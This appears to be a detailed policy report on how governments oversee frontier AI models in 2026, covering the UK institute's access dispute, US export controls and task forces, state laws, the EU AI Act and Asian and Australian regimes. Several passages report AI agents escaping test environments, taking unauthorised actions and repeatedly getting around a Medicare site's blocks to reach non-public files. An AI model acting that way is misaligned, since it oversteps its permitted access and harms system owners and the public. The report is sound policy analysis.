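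The evidence for the request is fairly good but entirely anonymous. Politico cited unnamed sources, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately responded to Bloomberg. The British government said the institute "continues to work closely with the US government", without confirming or denying the request. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks earlier, which is consistent with the request, but it is unproven that the request was the reason.

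On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about this (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the number may reflect the dates of the news coverage more than how long the testers lacked access.

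Narayan, by then the AI minister, made the firmest official statement in October. "I can confirm", he said, that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This doesn't settle Politico's report, which had named OpenAI and Anthropic, because the only model Narayan named was Google's. When a reporter asked about access in general, he said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

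OpenAI provided better evidence in December, when it said that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the public version had tighter restrictions on risky cyber requests. The institute's early access to OpenAI's models had therefore either survived the dispute or resumed after it. There is no comparable public evidence for Mythos 5.1.

### Does goodwill buy candour or dependence?

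Supporters of voluntary testing argue that companies show more to people who can't punish them. If a bad result could lead to a ban, the developer's lawyers would want to control what the testers see. Under the present arrangement, OpenAI's models went through Zero Energy with their safeguards off, which let testers measure what the models could do if someone defeated those protections. De Zoete similarly says that "trusted relationships" allow the institute to test models that represent big jumps in capability.

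Voluntary access can also be faster. UK AISI published its first Mythos results within a week of the model's announcement. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, according to The Next Web, and it didn't have Mythos 5.1 either. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, the EU's regulator, so this isn't a fair comparison of voluntary access and legal power, but it does suggest that an established relationship with a developer can matter more than market size.

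One argument against voluntary access is that an institute that depends on a company's goodwill to test its next model has a reason to soften or omit criticism, even if nobody asks it to. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. The Commons committee that reported in November put the lack of statutory powers to access models second on its list of weaknesses, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

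The public record doesn't settle whether the institute holds back criticism of developers. Its report on the agents that took unauthorised actions suggests it doesn't, since the report can't have pleased OpenAI or Anthropic. The cyber evaluations are weaker evidence of independence than they look, because a developer may not mind a government saying that its model is extraordinarily capable. A harder test would be whether the institute would publish a finding that a company's safeguards were inadequate when the company intended to release the model anyway. The institute did not publicly face that choice with either Mythos or Astra.

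Parliament has also struggled to arrange a meeting with the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, Liam Byrne (2026) complained that MPs had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September, when the institute offered a date on which members would be away. He wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The delay may just have been bad scheduling. But access still matters, because much of the institute's work is confidential and MPs are among the few outsiders who can ask whether it is too lenient with developers.

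When MPs raise the wider problem, ministers tend to point to other laws. Westminster Brief reports that when one member asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were insufficient, the minister replied that existing rules already cover AI at the point of use and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives the government powers over unregulated chatbots. Those rules apply to products that people already use and wouldn't give a tester access to a laboratory before a release.

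In the September dispute, Anthropic may have been willing to share Mythos 5.1. If the anonymous accounts are right, the obstacle was the US government, a problem that both sides of this argument tend to miss. A British access law would give developers a reason to resist a request from Washington to withhold a model, since refusing the British could cost them sales in the UK. But the law couldn't bind the White House, and a company caught between the two governments would probably give up the smaller market.

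Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats the US lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, saw a "worrying precedent" and a loss for safety generally, because he thinks UK AISI has more capacity than US CAISI.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it could help set requirements for private firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service could certify firms that meet them. The institute could also research how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. The first proposal would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and both would take time from the same technical staff.

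Institutes can also test any model whose weights have been published, because they can download it without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute compared two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as frontier models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. An institute that lost all its agreements could therefore still estimate what frontier models could do about half a year earlier. This would help with long-term planning but would come too late to warn about a new model.

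On balance, the argument that developers are more candid with an institute that has no legal powers is persuasive about the depth of testing. It is much weaker on whether a model gets tested at all, because the institute had good relations with Anthropic and still didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. The Commons committee's proposal for a separate regulator tries to keep the advantages of both approaches. Developers would probably be somewhat less candid, knowing that a bad result might reach the regulator, but they would find it harder to refuse a test altogether.

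### Five other designs

Much less is on record about what other institutes test, and most of it concerns plans and methods.

Japan's institute, which planned to do no research of its own, comes closest to a coordinating office. It has put much of its effort into guidance, including a 2024 guide to red-teaming. Its staff mainly advise others on how to attack models, whereas British staff do it themselves. Relying on partners' evaluations avoids duplicating expensive work, but if British testers lose access to a model, Japan may lose the results as well.

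Singapore's institute has paid particular attention to finished products, as its July 2026 paper on testing whole systems shows. In UK AISI's Zero Energy test, by contrast, staff removed the usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. Singapore's approach is better suited to finding the failures that ordinary users will meet. It also needs less from developers, since testers can examine many of these products once they are on sale, though by then it is too late to influence the release.

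Canada's safety institute gives outside researchers a formal role through its partnership with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supports academics. University scientists probably do some of the work that Britain gives to its own staff. This should make it easier to publish and to criticise companies, because an academic's career doesn't depend on access to the next pre-release model. The arrangement is less suitable for secret work, and the safety institute itself wants evaluators to withhold dangerous test questions.

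France built its institute, INESIA, from existing public bodies instead of recruiting a large new team. If these include Inria and LNE, they combine AI research with long experience of measurement. INESIA advises starting with light tests, which is more realistic for a government that can't spend five months on a single cyber range, as UK AISI could. However, light tests are more likely to miss an ability that appears only after many hours of work.

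India announced a hub-and-spoke design in January 2025, in which a central body would coordinate research by universities and other partners. Such a network could study Indian languages and local uses of AI that a team in London would probably neglect. It is less suited to testing unreleased frontier models, because a developer would have to trust several institutions with its model. India has not yet shown that any of its partners tests such models, and for now its institute looks more like a research programme than a counterpart to UK AISI.

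## How does the United States organise oversight?

Many of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government could regulate them far more directly than the British government can. Congress has not passed a law that does so, and developers' standing legal duties come from the states. In early December 2026, federal oversight consists mainly of a testing body without legal powers, a one-page pledge by six companies and a task force that is writing a report. The federal government can also use export controls, which it used in June to force two models off the market.

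### US CAISI and its new mandate

US CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and narrowed its focus to demonstrable national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones, and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. The British institute shifted its focus towards security in the same year, but ministers did not ask it to defend British companies from foreign rules.

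US CAISI kept the same main activity. It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for national-security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would also submit new models for testing (news digest SEN-X, 2026).

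An executive order of 2 June then tried to make early access more regular. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order also rules out mandatory licensing, but it was still contentious inside the administration. Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

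Like UK AISI, US CAISI has no formal powers. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues export licences and so can restrict the sales of a developer that disappoints CAISI's testers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic learned how much this could matter.

### Have export controls become a licensing system?

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A month later Mark MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argued that the United States now had a "de-facto licensing regime" for AI models. He wrote that officials use export controls to decide whether a model is available to the public, limited to approved users, or banned.

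The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to specific Chinese customers. This one covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

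The letter rested on two legal provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*:

- 15 CFR 744.22, a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries that includes China and Russia.
- 50 USC 4817(b)(1), a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

Neither fits the apparent reason for the order very well. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, used it to find software vulnerabilities and got it to write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of military-intelligence use and, as Gizmodo pointed out, didn't mention cybersecurity.

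It is also unclear whether answering a prompt is an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights or source code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government's best reply is probably that rivals can use distillation, training their own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. The Harvard essay counters that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule exempts that version. Lawfare was more favourable to the government, finding "at least a facially plausible legal framework". A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the letter a week later, so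 the courts may never decide the question.

The controls lasted 18 days. In return for their removal, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. According to Anthropic's own announcement, US CAISI tested the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

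OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to around 20 approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. On the same day, officials let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI called its own restriction voluntary and said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". GPT-5.6 reached the general public on 9 July, after US CAISI did more testing.

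The White House denies that it approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an approval process that involved Lutnick, according to Quartz (2026).

MacCarthy is right about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though "de facto" understates the licence requirement, which was formal for those 18 days. His description doesn't fit GPT-5.6, because the government used no export control. Refusing would still have been risky for a company, since Anthropic had lost its best models in an afternoon two weeks earlier.

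The word "regime" is harder to defend. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, also speaks of licensing, but he calls it "informal" and complains that it has "no consistent rules". A company can't apply for a licence under published conditions and plan its release around the answer. Since July, the formal rules have also moved away from licensing. In November the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule on the spread of AI technology, and with it the export-control entry for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That entry would have been a much firmer basis for licensing models. The new rule covers chips and remote access to computing power.

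The government has kept an emergency power over models without building a licensing system around it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the only models publicly known to have needed an export licence, but there could be others because "is informed" letters are private. Officials can also request restrictions without using this power, as they reportedly did in September when they asked for new models to be withheld from British testers.

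### What did six companies promise in September?

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term the same way. The Accord therefore covers the models these companies train and sell now.

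It fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company agreed to:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes them if they don't.
3. An independent external auditor who assesses the same controls.
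4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the work.

The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards. These meetings may cause legal trouble, because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development.

The third promise is the most substantial because it involves an outside auditor. But the auditor checks whether a company's controls work properly, and a model can be dangerous even if every control works as designed. None of the four layers gives US CAISI or any other agency a right to see the audit.

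There is no penalty for breaking the Accord's promises. Trump called them "morally binding", and the Accord says only that it may make sense to turn them into law "over time". It also has few signatories, and Microsoft, which agreed in May to give US CAISI its models, is not among them. Crowell & Moring point out that the Accord is presented as representing companies "deploying" frontier models as well as those training them, and thousands of businesses that deploy the models never signed.

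### A task force with 120 days

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other leading members are Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and government personnel chief Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to it, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

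The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend what the federal government should do. Its deadline is therefore about 1 February 2027, although its charter allows an extension, according to *The Task Force Is Real* in the newsletter thewhiterabbitreport (2026). The Force must consult companies, consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It has no regulatory authority of its own, and its creation set no binding safety standard, as VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes.

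Clayton's statements have been tougher than the Accord. He wants the public to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and said on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As an example, he cited Anthropic's agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. He said officials had told the company to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. Such an instruction may well work, but the government can give one only if it finds out about the incident.

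One idea under discussion would give much of the work of oversight back to the industry. Clayton may let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. FINRA works because the law makes most brokers join. Without a similar law, a developer expelled from an AI equivalent could carry on selling its models. The body would still be useful for agreeing common tests, and companies might share incident data with it more readily than with an intelligence chief.

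Since October, the United States has added coordination and enforcement, but no safety standard for developers. The Force first met in the last week of October to discuss how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating criminal and civil cases, with a focus on people and foreign states that misuse AI. It will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

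### The state laws that bind developers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

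The developer writes its own framework, including the level of risk it will accept. It breaks the law if it ignores its framework or hides an incident, but releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of about the same size. They too must publish their safety protocols, but have 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an oversight office inside its financial regulator, with staff whose regular job is to read developers' filings.

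Illinois' SB 315 adds safety audits to the transparency and reporting duties that the other states impose. Crowell & Moring single out Illinois for this, but their summary of state laws doesn't cover penalties or start dates. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 of 2026 create what the firm describes as a validation process for AI auditors. This process therefore directly affects auditors, and it will matter to developers mostly where another law, or the Accord, requires them to hire one.

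Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could threaten all five. The White House sent Congress a pre-emption plan in March 2026, but the plan had not become law when SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* discussed the June order. A bipartisan draft bill released around the same time would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Its new task force has absorbed one that the department created in January to challenge state AI laws.

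The Colorado case is a poor guide to what will happen to SB 53, because a rule about discriminatory decisions raises different legal questions from a duty to report accidents. Congress is the bigger threat to SB 53. Democrats won majorities there in November (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026), and they will probably want federal duties in exchange for giving up state ones. The FRONTIER Act, already before Congress, would require risk management and third-party evaluation. Such a deal could eliminate state laws and still leave developers with more obligations than they have today.

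### Would federal rules slow American companies down?

The administration's main argument against regulation is competition with China. Trump says that whoever leads in AI "wins" and that regulation would help China catch up. David Sacks, one of his advisers, said of a possible Chinese promise to slow down that "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to an international pause, but a much weaker one to a domestic duty to report incidents, which costs a company with billions in revenue very little and doesn't depend on Chinese behaviour.

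The events of June weaken supporters' further claim that freedom from rules lets companies release products quickly. Anthropic lost 18 days with Fable 5, and the public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, even though the policy rejects mandatory clearance. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process". A statute with published tests and deadlines might delay more releases than the present system does, but companies could plan for the delays.

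The argument from existing powers is stronger. Ferguson's FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to demand documents and testimony from executives. Liability law can also make a company pay for damage that its agents cause. Clayton said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." None of this needs a new law, but it all happens after something has gone wrong, which is little help if the harm comes from a biological weapon.

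David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, said that self-regulation "is no substitute for hard law". Congressman Don Beyer criticised the June order for still leaving companies free to release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Anthropic wants mandatory federal rules. While its models were offline in June, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Ferguson suspects that large companies use safety worries to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. They do have an incentive to, since a company with thousands of staff can handle paperwork that would put a start-up out of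 business. But lawmakers can exempt small firms, as California did with its revenue threshold, and officials could use the power Anthropic asked for against its own models.

### The four questions applied

| | Who examines the model? | On what authority? | When? | What follows from a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Government testers | The developer's consent | Mainly before release | Talks with the developer and officials |
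| White House Accord | Company staff and an external auditor | A voluntary promise | During training and use | A report to a board committee |
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department officials | Export law, with disputed reach | At any time; in June, after release | An immediate licence requirement |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | State law | Before release and after incidents | A fine if the developer breaks its framework or fails to report |
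| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, with a state office overseeing it | State law | Before release and after incidents, from 2027 | A fine for breaking the law's duties |

The export-control letter appears to be the only federal tool described here that can stop a release, but it applies only to foreigners. If US CAISI found that a new model could teach a novice to break into company networks, Commerce could forbid the developer to serve anyone abroad, but the developer could still sell the model to American citizens, including those who might use it for hacking. Fable 5 became unavailable in the United States only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American. A company that verifies its users' citizenship could keep its model on the US market.

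## Where is oversight written into law?

California can fine a developer for ignoring its own safety framework. The European Union goes further, and its regulator can demand access to a model, test it and order it off the market. South Korea imposes some similar duties but with very small fines. Japan's law mostly promotes AI, and Australia has announced a regulator but not yet set it up.

### Which models the EU puts in its strictest class

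The EU's 2024 AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced models and could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. The Commission's examples include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

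Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate of that figure is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption applies. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the same model would fall well below it.

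Halden has two weeks to notify the Commission once it crosses the line or knows that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, though the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also designate a model below the line for reasons such as its capabilities or number of users. This matters because computing power is a crude measure of danger. Its main advantage is that a company can calculate it before training starts.

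### What Halden has to do

Like every provider of a general-purpose model, Halden must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Because its model carries systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
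- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Halden doesn't need anyone's approval before release. It does its own evaluation, and the AI Office can check later.

These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice with more detail, which it published in July 2025. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, for instance, and two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Signing is voluntary. A company that declines still has to obey the Act, and must show the AI Office some other way in which it complies. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes, while Meta refused in 2025. (The list of more than 180 signatories that the Commission published in August 2026 belongs to a different code,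 on labelling AI-generated content.)

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of very capable models to test them, but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. The Code does require external testers, with exceptions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that the Act itself requires them, but a company that hadn't signed the Code could reasonably dispute that.

### What a breach could cost

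The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information under Article 91. If that information is insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and require access to it, including to its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

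Under Article 101, the Commission could fine Halden solely for refusing to open its model to an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Halden's turnover last year was €4 billion, so its maximum fine would be €120 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum of €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so an actual fine could be far smaller, and Halden could challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice.

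The maximum fine, three per cent of a year's turnover, is about eleven days of revenue. A company that believed it was in a race might pay it. Losing the European market would cost more. If Halden made a fifth of its sales in the EU, withdrawing would cost it €800 million a year in revenue, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine in under eight weeks.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about security, external evaluations and post-release monitoring. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training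 data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

A second round of questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, even a strict reporting deadline is of limited use, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

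Some newspapers had already called the earlier requests an investigation, but in November Virkkunen said only that an investigation was possible and that requests for information always come first. The Office was still analysing the first replies. The EU had therefore not yet tested its power to recall a model.

The Office also has little experience examining models. According to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, it was adding 38 people when enforcement began, and it can interview a company's staff and take confidential tips from whistleblowers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that in September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing advanced models itself. The Commission would not say which models it hoped to test there.

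### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Several of the worst incidents of 2026, including the agent escapes, happened during such work, and some legal experts told reporters that the Act therefore doesn't apply to those incidents.

A Commission official said the EU won't apply the AI Act during testing. But the official said the Act does apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face, by the official's account. According to Punto Informatico, this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

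The Act's wording favours developers more than the official's answer suggests. Article 2 gives the Commission some support, because it says that testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs, and an agent that breaks out by accident hardly fits that definition. A court might still accept the Commission's reading, because otherwise a developer would have fewer duties for a model that attacked a European company before release than for one that did so afterwards, which seems absurd.

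### Rules the EU has postponed, and uses it leaves out

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products with their own safety rules, such as machinery, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

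None of this postponed the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Somewhat oddly, a company selling recruitment software has another year before the main duties apply, while the developer of the underlying model is already subject to the AI Office's oversight. This order is probably right for frontier safety, but it doesn't help job applicants whom a biased system rejects in the meantime.

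The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, because EU governments insisted on keeping control of national security. If Halden sells one model to both the public and a defence ministry, the Act still covers the public version, but it doesn't cover a system Halden builds only for the ministry, whatever that system can do. The AI Office may therefore never see some systems designed to be dangerous.

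### South Korea has the duties but hardly any fines

The EU's duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and officials called it the first law in the world with safety requirements for frontier AI, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That description is accurate only if the EU is excluded. Both Korea and the EU use technical thresholds, although the newspaper contrasted Korea's with a European approach based on how people use AI.

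The Korean safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI. The law's enforcement decree sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's, and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. A company whose system meets these criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, keep a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. In January the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Developers have since released much stronger models, including Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, so that judgement may be out of date.

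Other parts of the law apply to more companies. Providers must label AI-generated content, and companies using "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy and finance have extra duties. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in Korea, whom the ministry can hold responsible, if it meets any one of three conditions: worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million), Korean revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google both qualified at the start, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) reports that officials expected only a handful of companies to need a representative.

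The penalties are small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and The Korea Herald reports that the government will impose one only on a company that ignores an order to correct a problem. For a firm with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum is 0.003% of revenue, a thousandth of the EU's 3%. Korea also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry won't investigate or punish anyone. As of early December 2026, the safety duties are therefore legally binding, but the ministry isn't enforcing them.

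The same law gives Korea's safety institute a legal basis, which the British institute still lacks. This makes the Korean institute harder for a future government to abolish quietly. Its job is to assess safety and trustworthiness, while the ministry keeps the power to issue orders and fines. The law doesn't give the institute its own right to demand a model from a developer.

South Korea's deputy minister for AI policy, Kim Kyeong-man, acknowledged the limits of the country's AI Act, saying it passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going" (CoinGeek, *South Korea’s AI Act comes into force with safety measures*, 2026). The modest law may still prove useful, because a government can raise a fine or end a grace period more easily than it can pass a first law.

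### Japan's law relies on cooperation

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, mainly to help the country develop and use more AI. The Act created a headquarters, led by the prime minister, that prepares a national plan. It also requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, but sets no fine for those that don't.

Japan's government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give the companies involved guidance and advice. This may influence large Japanese firms, which have other dealings with the same ministries and a reputation to protect. It is much less likely to dissuade a foreign developer that has decided to release a risky model. Japan's safety institute, mainly an adviser and coordinator, can't compel such a developer either. Developers in Japan do have binding duties under other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, but none specific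 to frontier models.

### The Medicare incident and Australia's change of course

Until the middle of 2026 Australia looked more like Japan. In November 2025 Ayres and Charlton announced a body that would evaluate emerging capabilities and share information (*Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). It would also advise existing regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. In a May 2026 speech, Andrew Charlton, the minister responsible for digital technology, was still explaining why there was no single AI regulator. He said AI would be part of "every single part of our economy", according to MLex's summary, *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026).

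On 18 June an OpenAI agent running on a prototype model still in training got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site blocked it several times before it got around the restrictions, as cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* reported. The agent reached non-public files and was able to write data to an internal server, but it doesn't appear to have taken anyone's personal information. Other federal and state data collections were also affected, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

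OpenAI told the government about the breach in September by sending a message to a general email address that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The company later apologised for the breach and its slow response. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct consequences had been minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

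Albanese announced on 15 July that Australia would put AI standards into law, two months before OpenAI told his government about its breach. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, presented those standards as building on the government's expectations for data centres. Much of the July plan concerned electricity, copyright and jobs. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report, describes the planned regulator as a response to the breach.

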